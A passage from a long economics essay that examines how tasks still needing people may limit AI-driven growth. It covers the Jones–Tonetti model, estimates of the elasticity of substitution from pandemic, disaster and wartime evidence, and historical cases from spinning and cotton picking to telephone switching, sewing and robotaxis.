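| Gain from perfect cognitive work | 50% | 19% |
| Income in 2060, compared with constant growth | 19% higher | 13% higher |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The change does not alter the direction of the results, but the exact figures are not very reliable. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that ChatGPT's estimates were the main weakness in their results.

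### Two speeds

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on finding ideas, and ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel. Research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. Tasks that still need people slow the flywheel, because people improve at only 0.5% a year. The model also assumes that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which slows it further.

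They run the model at two speeds. In the slow case, which they describe as AI continuing the historical pattern, machines keep the 3.6-point annual lead they had in private business. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points and firms automated about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year.

In the slow case, growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant, a difference few people would notice over a working life. In the fast case, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones showed in May 2026 make both cases slightly faster, with growth in the fast case reaching 13% by 2040.

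Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks the point at which the model stops being usable. The model's only inputs are labour and capital. As Conversable Economist points out, AI will not create more land or natural resources, so an economy growing that fast would run into limits that the model leaves out.

The calendar dates in the fast case also need care, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the US average of the past 150 years, and no such jump happened. A better reading is that weak links would delay the explosion until about forty years after machines of every kind, including those that wire buildings and lift patients, begin to improve as fast as computers have.

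The fast case is a recent addition. In February, Jones and Tonetti presented their work at Markus' Academy, an online seminar at Princeton, and the summary of the talk described "a 75-year delay" before explosive growth. Jones's slides from that month also showed only one speed. Anyone who cites the model for the view that AI will change little before 2100 is therefore relying on an older draft, or on only one of the two cases in the current one.

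### Three endings

Whatever the speed, the long run depends on what happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti do not think that history can settle this, so they simulate three possibilities:

| Tasks that people keep | Growth in the long run | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Explodes | Rises to 100% |
| 3% for ever | Speeds up, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Falls to zero |
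| A share that shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Slow case: approaches 19% a year. Fast case: explodes | Settles at about 36% |

If machines eventually do everything, output depends only on capital, which produces more capital, and no bottleneck limits growth. If people instead keep 3% of the tasks, automated goods become so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Growth then falls to the rate at which those people get better at their work, an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that may not be automated for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport, and rewiring a renovated building.

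In the slow case, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in 2060 whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or for growth of 0.5% a year. In the fast case, the paths visibly diverge within decades.

When the human share shrinks without ever reaching zero, the result turns on how strongly ideas feed back into further ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure this with

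Φ = λ/(1−φ) · (θₕ + θₘ · s/(1−s))

where s is capital's long-run share of income. The parameters θₕ and θₘ give the percentage by which 1% more ideas improves people and machines. λ describes how well extra research spending turns into ideas, and φ describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. A negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1, φ = −2, θₕ = 0.5 and s = 0.36, the slow case (θₘ = 4.13) gives Φ = 0.95 and the fast case (θₘ = 9.96) gives 2.06.

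Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth, here 1% a year. A Φ of 0.95 gives the 19% in the table, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate.

The slow case is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that small changes in the inputs greatly change the long-run prediction. At Φ = 0.90, long-run growth would be 9% instead of 19%, and at Φ = 1.01 it would explode. In the January slides, the private business data gave a Φ of 1.40, so growth in this same case was explosive. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is much more robust, since both versions produced it.

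### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Both speeds are based on past data, and the main objection is that AI makes the past a poor guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that a growth economist would have recognized the building blocks of the January draft ten years earlier, and that nothing in the draft is specific to AI. He finds this reasonable for measuring past automation, but he thinks the progress of the last three to five years should change how economists set up the forecast. For example, AI may help scientists combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ.

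If AI raised φ from −2 to −1, ideas would still get harder to find, but less steeply, and the first factor in the formula for Φ would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In the slow case, this would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion eventually, though not a quick one.

Coey also proposes a third kind of worker, digital labour, which would grow with investment instead of with population. That would relieve the shortage of people wherever software can do the task. It would do little for wiring until someone gave the digital worker hands. Another of his suggestions seems more relevant to physical work. In the model, a machine either does a task or has no part in it, whereas in reality an electrician with AI guidance may work faster without handing the task over. If that is common, human tasks would improve by more than 0.5% a year and hold growth back less. Coey admits that proposing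 such extensions is far easier than building them. (Others have built models in which research turns towards the bottlenecks, and these grow faster.)

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century in which each machine learned one job, whereas about a decade ago AI systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Once robots can learn physical work in general, he argues, the many remaining human tasks will be automated at roughly the same time. He expects such robots around 2030, and calculates that the slow case implies nothing comparable until the 2040s or later.

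The point about the data is fair, because a trend in which each industry slowly built its own special machines is little guide to a machine that any industry could use. McCluskey's dates have weaker support. He relies on measurements by the evaluator METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks on a computer, and claims that the trend will extend to physical work. He also thinks that robot software now needs mainly more data and computing power, and that the hardware problems are ordinary engineering. But in 2026 the makers of leading humanoid robots would not promise that their machines could manage every staircase or doorway. Ordinary engineering can also be slow, and Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the DARPA race of 2005.

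By ChatGPT's count, people still did 19% of the listed tasks in 2023. To bring that down to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly eight times the rate in the computer industry. McCluskey's forecast for 2030 does not quite require this, because robots could outperform people before most firms had bought any. But for growth to reach 30% by 2040, manufacturers would have to build robots in enormous numbers and firms would have to buy them.

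The fast case already includes a good part of his argument. It assumes a sharp break with the past in every industry and leads to explosive growth if machines can do everything. The gap between 13% and 30% growth in 2040 is large, but both rates would be far above any the United States has sustained. The disagreement is mostly about when general-purpose robots arrive.

McCluskey's claim that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour is too strong. He expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and a shortage of electricity caps output in the same way as a shortage of electricians if nothing can replace it. The difference is that machines can build power plants, while no investment produces a new adult worker in less than about twenty years. Weak links therefore slow growth temporarily if the economy can manufacture more of them, but can hold it down permanently if it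 cannot.

He leaves some human tasks, such as dementia care and sport, out of his forecast because he considers them unnecessary for expanding Elon Musk's companies. Like Karnofsky, he focuses on the few activities that build more machines, whereas Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy. Rewiring a renovated building is harder to leave out, because factories need electrical work too.

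## How easily one input replaces another: the measurements

All of these forecasts depend on σ, but nobody has directly measured σ between tasks. Economists therefore infer it from how firms substitute between workers and machines, from what happened when an input became very cheap, and from disasters that suddenly cut off an input.

### Machines for workers

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour, and measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience. At a value of 1, no input puts a ceiling on output.

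They argue that this average is far too high. An estimate's size should be unrelated to its precision, but in this literature the least precise studies tend to report the largest elasticities, as one would expect if researchers with noisy data kept trying specifications until they got a significant positive result. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Also giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use data on the demand for capital as well as for labour, lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.6.

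Jones and Tonetti cite the 0.3. That figure involves more judgement than the 0.5 because it depends on which methods one trusts. Other economists who cite the same review take 0.5 as its main result.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual American factories. They compared plants in places with high and low wages, using wage differences that came from causes such as a pleasant climate, which attracts workers but should not affect how a factory runs. Within a plant, the elasticity was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.5 to 0.7, because customers also respond. When wages rise, goods from plants with few workers become relatively cheap, and buyers switch to them. In the simplest version of their model,

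σ(sector) = (1 − χ) · σ(plant) + χ · ε

where ε is how strongly customers switch between products when prices change, and χ runs from 0, if all plants use the same mix of machines and workers, to 1, if each plant uses only one or the other. For example, a plant elasticity of 0.4, an ε of 3 and a χ of 0.07 give 0.58 for the sector, a little over a third of which comes from customers switching.

The formula shows why the economy may not have a rigid bottleneck even if every factory does. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that factories that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1, if the factories differ in the right way.

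Estimating σ requires an assumption about technology, even with perfect data on wages, machines and workers. For example, Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that capital per worker in the US private sector grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than the cost of capital. If technology raised the productivity of workers and machines equally, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But the same figures fit a σ of 0.5 if workers' productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than that of machines, since more productive workers need more machines to go with them.

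Young's own estimate, from 61 industries, is about 0.5. To get it, he assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, an assumption he calls "heroic" and tests in several ways. He also calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for the productivity of both capital and labour to have risen over the period. A low σ therefore implies that the measured productivity of capital fell during the computer age. The task model explains such a fall, but someone who rejects that model has more reason to doubt the low estimates.

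### Why σ between tasks may be lower still

Suppose electricians become 10% more expensive. A builder can spend more on other tasks, such as planning the layout more carefully so that it needs less cable, or give one of the electricians' tasks to a machine. Both responses raise the amount of capital per worker, so both count towards the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Only the first depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital–labour elasticity as an upper bound on the σ in their model.

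*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) shows the second response on its own. It tracks thousands of firms' spending on online labour marketplaces and AI providers from 2021 to 2025, and finds firms replacing labour with AI. This is useful evidence on how quickly machines take over tasks they can do, but it provides little evidence on how an economy copes with the tasks they cannot do.

The figure for capital and labour sets only an upper bound on σ between tasks, so if it is 0.5 to 0.7, σ between tasks could be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. Perfect cognitive work would then raise output by 84%, 19% or 5%, according to the formula for unlimited supply. The historical results are less sensitive to σ. Even with σ at 0.1, Jones and Tonetti find that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth in private business, compared with 87% in their main case. The estimates are therefore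 good evidence that output has a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling remains very uncertain.

### The falling share of income paid to computers

Jones and Tonetti's second piece of evidence is the share of income in US private business that goes to computers. As computing became very cheap, this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes cheaper should take a smaller share of spending, because buyers don't increase their use of it enough to make up for the lower price.

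Computing's share fell, as their model predicts, but by less than a σ of 0.3 implies. With two inputs, the ratio of one input's share to the other's is proportional to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose computing has become 90% cheaper relative to everything else since 2000, which is probably an underestimate. If firms had kept using computers for the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share to about 0.9%. It fell only to 3.0%, which implies a σ of about 0.84.

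Jones and Tonetti can answer that computers also took over new tasks, which pushed their share back up. That is plausible, and it would explain why the share rose in the late 1990s even as chips got cheaper. But the share would then reflect two opposing forces, and nobody could infer σ from it without knowing how many tasks computers took over.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. It is 1.3 percentage points when measured from 2000, the peak of an investment boom, but 0.7 when measured from the level before the boom. The figures also cover information-processing equipment, so they could miss a shift in spending from hardware to software.

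Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* uses a broader measure that combines information technology with intellectual property, for a panel of European countries. It finds that this capital substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements labour. The falling computer share is therefore a weak basis for predicting that AI's share of income will shrink in the same way. The finding is still compatible with a low σ between tasks, because the estimate would also include tasks that moved from people to computers.

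### The pandemic as an experiment

The highest estimate in this debate comes from the shift to remote work in 2020. In Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* (2025), Matthew Barnett asked what would happen if AI could do everything people can do from home on a computer. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in O\*NET, and it labelled about 34% of them as remote.

Barnett studied how well remote work replaces on-site work by looking at what happened when about a third of American workers suddenly started working from home. US output fell by roughly 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and part of the fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the standard formula to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He used 10 for an optimistic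 scenario and 0.5 for a pessimistic one.

The two values lead to completely different economies. With a weight of 0.34 on remote work, a thousand times as many remote workers, and no change in work on site, the formula gives

σ = 10: Y = (0.34 · 1000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) ≈ 300

σ = 0.5: Y = 1 / (0.34/1000 + 0.66) ≈ 1.5

The second figure rises to about 1.9 if half of the displaced remote workers move to jobs on site. Barnett's results for the second case range from 1.5 to 3, depending on how many move. In his text, he says only that output in the first case would grow more than tenfold, which he considers more likely than a doubling.

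The pandemic is poor evidence for a σ of 10. Accountants who worked from home were doing the same task in a different place, which doesn't show whether more accounting could replace bricklaying. The tasks that moved home were also the ones that moved most easily, and heavy government spending supported output at the same time. Barnett says that many more tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along than people had thought. He argues that this would not change his conclusion, because AI could then take over more of the economy. He is right that AI could take over more, but with σ at 0.5, even a remote share of 60% would multiply output by only 2.5 if nobody changes jobs.

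Barnett also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raised the likely value to about 4. But skill is an imperfect proxy for working remotely, because some highly skilled workers, such as electricians and surgeons, have to work in person.

### How a high average can collapse

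A published reply to Barnett makes a more general objection, which would apply even if he had measured σ perfectly. An elasticity describes how an economy responds to small changes in its current mix of inputs, and it may be quite different after a thousandfold change.

The reply illustrates this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Remote work provides 75% of the inputs in accounting and 25% in bricklaying. Within each trade, remote and on-site work are almost perfect complements, with an elasticity of 0.01, but customers switch easily between the two products, with an elasticity of 44. When remote work becomes cheaper, customers buy accounting instead of brickwork. As a result, the elasticity between remote and on-site work across the whole economy, measured today, is about 10, the same as in Barnett's optimistic scenario.

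As remote work becomes abundant, on-site workers move from bricklaying to accounting, where each unit of output needs only a third as much of their time. Once they have all moved, customers can't switch any further. Because accounting still needs some on-site work, output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level, not 300 times.

The same thing happens in Oberfield and Raval's formula. A high ε raises the average only while producers differ in their mix of inputs. When nearly all production comes from one kind of producer, χ approaches zero and the average approaches the low elasticity within the firm.

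The result depends on how little on-site work the most flexible trade needs. In another version of the example, accounting is 99% remote, and output grows about fiftyfold before it stalls. The reply shows that data from the pandemic could not distinguish between the two versions, but it does not show which is closer to the real economy. An elasticity of 44 is also an extreme choice.

The low elasticities in the example are less extreme than they look. In 2019 the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi used elasticities of 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries, 0.5 between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital, and 0.001 between different purchased inputs. Barnett's lower limit of 0.5 came from models of how people substitute between food and other goods, so there is no particular reason to treat it as the lowest value for tasks in a factory.

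### When an input disappears

Disasters provide a cleaner test than wages do, because firms don't choose them. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and interrupted the supply of parts to factories abroad. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar used confidential US data to compare the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which bought many parts from Japan, with similar firms that did not. They had no monthly production figures for individual firms, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy for its output.

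Output at the Japanese subsidiaries fell by about the same percentage as their imported inputs, as expected if production needs inputs in fixed proportions. Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials, and of only about 0.03 between materials and the firm's own workers and machines, so extra staff could not replace missing parts. But the shortage lasted only months, and a firm that expects its usual parts back soon has little reason to redesign its product.

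Germany faced a longer shortage in 2022. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas, and industry leaders warned that a sudden cutoff would bring down whole supply chains. That March, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues forecast that ending Russian energy imports, which would leave Germany with about 30% less gas, would reduce its GDP by between 0.5% and 3%.

Most of the disagreement came down to whether σ was zero or merely very small. Suppose gas accounts for 1% of an economy's spending:

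| σ between gas and everything else | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Raising the elasticity of substitution from 0 to 0.1 changes the outcome from a catastrophe to a mild recession, while raising it further to 0.5 makes comparatively little difference. An elasticity of 0.1 is still very low compared with the estimates in the capital–labour studies.

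Russia cut off the gas in the summer of 2022. A year later, Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann found that Germany had replaced much of it with gas from other countries and reduced its consumption by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Production fell sharply in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but total industrial production fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession. Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own prediction, but nobody disputes that Germany avoided a collapse.

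The German case is a less complete test than it seems. The largest help came from buying gas elsewhere, which is not substitution. Firms also had several months' warning, and households could turn down the heating. Still, the outcome is very hard to reconcile with fixed proportions for the economy as a whole, even though many individual plants could not run without gas.

In the Second World War, Allied planners looked for an input with no substitute and chose ball bearings. Every tank and aircraft engine needed them, and about half of Germany's production was in one town, Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked it in August and October 1943. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that the first raid cut production there by 38%. Yet the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the campaign against bearings had measurably affected essential war production. German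 firms had used up stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, moved machinery to other sites, and redesigned equipment to need fewer or simpler bearings.

In the early 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson argued from cases like this that planners go wrong when they sort goods into essential and inessential ones. A country may be unable to fight without any bearings, but if it loses a third of them, it gives up only the least important third of their uses and has the trouble of finding alternatives. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* he made the same argument about food in Britain, which depended heavily on imports yet survived blockades in three major wars.

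Speer's account partly supports the planners. He thought that rapid, repeated attacks on all the bearing plants would have stopped armaments production within about four months. The Allies instead waited months after the October raid before attacking Schweinfurt again, which gave the Germans time to adapt.

### Weeks, months and years

Inputs become easier to replace when there is more time to adjust, which explains why the measurements seem to conflict. A factory that loses a component can do little in the first few weeks except use up its stocks. Germany could switch fuels and suppliers within a winter. The American plants in Oberfield and Raval's data had often had years to adapt to local wages, and the pair's estimate rises from 0.5–0.7 to a higher value, still below 1, once technology can also respond. Coey expects technology to respond strongly in this way to AI, because a task that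 holds everything else back is the most profitable to improve. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this response because its new ideas are not aimed at any particular task.

Forecasts that apply a σ near zero to a whole decade are therefore too pessimistic, and forecasts that apply a long-run σ to next year are too optimistic. A half-built data centre cannot do without its electricians, but one that opens in five years could use factory-made wiring modules, and its developer could train electricians or hire them away from less urgent work. Olson's argument matters most for hiring them away. A small, rich industry can draw on scarce workers from the entire economy, so it may escape a shortage that still holds back everyone else.

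None of this shows that producers can do without a step. German firms turned to oil, imported chemicals and Norwegian gas, all of which already existed. If no machine can yet repair a certain pump, a firm can eventually buy pumps that break less often, but a person still has to repair the ones that break.

The change is also far larger than any in the data. When Germany cut its gas use by a fifth, the ratio of other inputs to gas rose by about 25%. Barnett's scenario multiplies the ratio of remote to on-site work by up to a thousand. Even if a long-run σ of 0.7 held over that range, making tasks that account for 42% of costs free, with the rest unchanged, would raise output to at most 3.6 times its current level. Removing that limit would require machines to take over the remaining tasks, and elasticities measured before such machines exist can't be used to predict when that will happen.

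## What earlier automation shows about stubborn steps

Measurements of σ cannot show when a machine will take over a task, but history gives some idea of how long it can take. In textiles, cotton farming, telephone service, clothing and taxis, one step still needed people long after machines had changed the work around it. The resulting shortages of workers built up over years, unlike a sudden loss of gas or ball bearings, so producers had time to respond. In most of these cases, they found more workers long before a machine could do the step.

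### Spinning and weaving

In 1733 the English inventor John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. Supplying one weaver already took several spinners, so when weavers got faster, yarn ran short. Spinning stayed slow for about thirty years, until James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton built machines between the 1760s and 1779 that spun many threads at once.

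That reversed the shortage, because mills could now spin more yarn than weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and in 1813 Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms. Output still grew, and Britain used roughly eight times as much raw cotton in 1800 as in 1780. Manufacturers gave the extra yarn to more hand weavers, whose numbers rose, by rough estimates, from 75,000 in 1795 to about 240,000 in the early 1820s. Better power looms then displaced most of them within about thirty years.

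The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg saw a general pattern in this sequence. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), he argued that imbalances between connected steps direct inventors' attention. The profit motive cannot explain why inventors work on one step rather than another, because firms always want to cut costs and do not care which ones. But once one step becomes faster than the next, the firm cannot get the full benefit of its new machine until it fixes the slower step, and everybody in the workshop can see which step is holding it back.

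His examples include the bicycle boom of the early 1890s, when a new tool shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than drills could bore the inside. Manufacturers solved the problem with an oil-fed drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. In 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited a steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous limit of about 22. Existing lathes could not stand the strain, so toolmakers redesigned their frames, gears and controls over the following decade. The new lathes were so much stronger that factories found further uses for them.

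Both of those problems were easy to solve, since the oil drill already existed and toolmakers knew how to build a heavier lathe. The power loom took much longer, although the shortage of weavers was just as obvious. An imbalance therefore helps predict what inventors will work on but is a poor guide to when they will succeed.

Rosenberg thought that strikes directed invention in the same way. When skilled spinners in Manchester stopped work, the mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could run without the spinners, and in 1825 he invented the self-acting mule. William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine during a strike of boilermakers. With it, by his account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day, which is sixteen times as many per worker-hour.

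He believed this mechanism had worked less well in farming. Factories had mechanics on hand who could recognise and solve problems, but farmers seldom had the training, so many of their problems had to wait for agricultural colleges and specialists.

### Cotton picking

Inventors patented the first mechanical cotton pickers in 1850. More than 1,800 patents followed over the next century, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, but no machine succeeded until International Harvester built one in 1942. The main problem was that the earlier machines gathered leaves and stems along with the fibre. An observer at one of Angus Campbell's trials complained about how dirty the cotton was. Campbell, who lived in Chicago, built a picker in 1889 and then made annual trips to the South for 20 years to test improvements, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King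 Cotton*.

The American cotton crop nevertheless grew from a little over 2 million bales in 1850 to about 18 million in 1926, almost all of it picked by hand. Planters used more land and more people. Before the Civil War they forced enslaved people to do the work, and afterwards they relied mainly on sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop.

Hand picking also held back machines for other tasks. A landlord who needed many pickers for a few weeks in autumn had to keep their families on the plantation all year, so a tractor for the spring ploughing would have saved very little. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) reports that informed observers in the 1920s did not expect large machines to spread to the earlier tasks until somebody had built a working mechanical picker.

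Landlords began to replace tenants and mules with wage workers and machinery in the 1930s, more than a decade before the mechanical cotton picker went on sale. Whatley attributes this to the Depression and the farm policy meant to end it. The government's programme made rights to land more valuable without guaranteeing tenants a share, and landlords could now count on finding workers to pick the crop at harvest time without housing them all year. This change in the labour market eased the bottleneck even though picking was still done entirely by hand.

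The contracts may also help explain why the picker took so long. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argues that annual labour contracts discouraged both partial mechanisation and invention. He defends this view in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (1987) against scholars who blame small farms, cheap labour, the environment and the cotton plant. The effects of contracts and cheap labour are hard to separate, because a region with plenty of cheap labour had little reason to change its contracts.

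People took the mechanical cotton picker seriously years before it reached the market. The brothers John and Mack Rust demonstrated one in 1936. Within two weeks, Time reported, US agriculture secretary Henry Wallace was repeating a warning that an efficient picker might displace over half a million tenant families. Commercial production did not begin until 1948, at International Harvester.

After that, the change was quick. Machines harvested 10% of the US crop by 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later (Heinicke and Grove, 2008, *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*). The south-eastern states reached 10% only in 1960, but took just nine more years to reach 90%. Heinicke and Grove find that southern customs and institutions did little to slow the machine once factories were mass-producing it. Climate mattered more. A mechanical picker could work four times as many hours per season in the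 dry West as in the humid South, where weeding before the harvest also remained labour-intensive until better methods arrived in the 1960s.

### Telephone switching

Early telephone operators connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced the last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why this took AT&T so long, since it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s.

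For its first few decades, until about 1917, the switch could not match the operators' speed and accuracy. AT&T had also designed its whole business around operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial with only digits could not enter a name. AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could dial the start of the name as part of the number. It also needed new handsets and directories, different accounting and sometimes new buildings, and it had to teach its customers to dial.

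Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show that such connections can block the adoption of a worthwhile machine. In the following example, an activity such as billing depends on switching, and the two together start at a cost of 1. Each task done by machine lowers the cost by 0.10, and using the same method for both tasks lowers it by another 0.15.

| Switching | Billing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
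| By hand | By hand | 0.85 |
| By machine | By hand | 0.90 |
| By machine | By machine | 0.65 |

Replacing only the operators raises the cost, even though the switch is cheaper than they are. Replacing both cuts the cost by almost a quarter, but the firm must then buy new equipment for every activity that depends on switching. In a small market, that investment may never pay off.

AT&T hired more operators while it worked on these problems. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of calls in the US telephone industry grew about sixfold and employment about fivefold, and in 1930 the industry had nearly 190,000 operators. But the work grew faster than the network, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. One writer warned in 1930 that if AT&T kept growing at the same rate, it would soon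 need most of the young women in American cities.

AT&T automated its largest cities first because hiring was failing there. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The rest took another 38 years, largely because AT&T had much less to gain from automating a small exchange with a few operators.

Telephone exchanges still needed people after automation. AT&T's engineers had expected dialling to reduce the number of operators by 70% to 80%, but in cities of up to 100,000 people the drop was just under half, because operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. The exchanges also took on more clerks and mechanics. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the next generation of young women got other jobs, many of them clerical. They also found that existing operators were more likely than others to be in worse-paid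 work or out of work ten years later.

### Sewing

The sewing machine, which Elias Howe patented in the United States in 1846, automated stitching, but a person still has to pick up a single layer of fabric, line it up with another and guide both through the curves of a sleeve or collar. Cloth stretches and folds as it moves, so a robot cannot rely on it keeping the same shape. The bundles of cable in a car present the same difficulty. Machines now sew buttonholes, pockets and straight hems with little help. Japan's government funded a large research programme on automatic sewing in the 1980s, but people working at sewing machines still assemble most of the world's clothes.

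The clothing industry has grown quickly regardless. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation estimated in 2017 that world clothing production had roughly doubled in 15 years. Companies expanded by moving the work to places with lower wages. US clothing manufacturers employed more than 900,000 people in 1990 and fewer than 100,000 by the early 2020s. Bangladesh exported almost no garments in the late 1970s, but its garment factories now employ about 4 million people.

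Low wages also make automation less attractive. Suppose a worker sews ten shirts an hour. At $20 an hour, the sewing costs $2 a shirt, and a robot that rents for $15 an hour is cheaper if it works as fast as the person. At $1 an hour, the sewing costs 10 cents a shirt, and the same robot has to sew 150 shirts an hour to break even. A robot that nearly matched a human worker would therefore have been marketable in the United States in 1990 but not in Bangladesh.

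Hiring lets an industry produce more without producing much more per worker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy that had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 would have lost most of its later productivity growth. A slow step can therefore hold back living standards for decades, even while the industry's total output grows rapidly.

### Robotaxis

Google began its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger on public roads with nobody else on board, and in 2020 the company opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), but the fleet was still only about 4,000 cars that October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Meanwhile, ride-hailing companies such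 as Uber met the demand for rides by signing up millions of human drivers.

For much of that time the obstacle was reliability in rare situations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has long covered self-driving cars, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. People thought they could extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, but that date proved very hard to predict. The O-ring model suggests that 99% was not enough because each trip involves many decisions and one bad decision can spoil it.

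Waymo's driving software now works well enough to carry paying passengers, and other steps limit how fast the service grows. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures Waymo reports to the state regulator. In September 2026 the company completed about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year before. But it had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides in July and August fell about 9% below June's level. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

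People also still do some of the work. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grew in proportion to the miles driven. Each intervention may be very short, so a few people could perhaps support a large fleet, but if the rate stayed the same, ten times as many miles would still require ten times as much help.

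The company reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The fleet would have to double about every six months, far faster than its rides in California have been growing. This would also be expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, though it also includes other businesses (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

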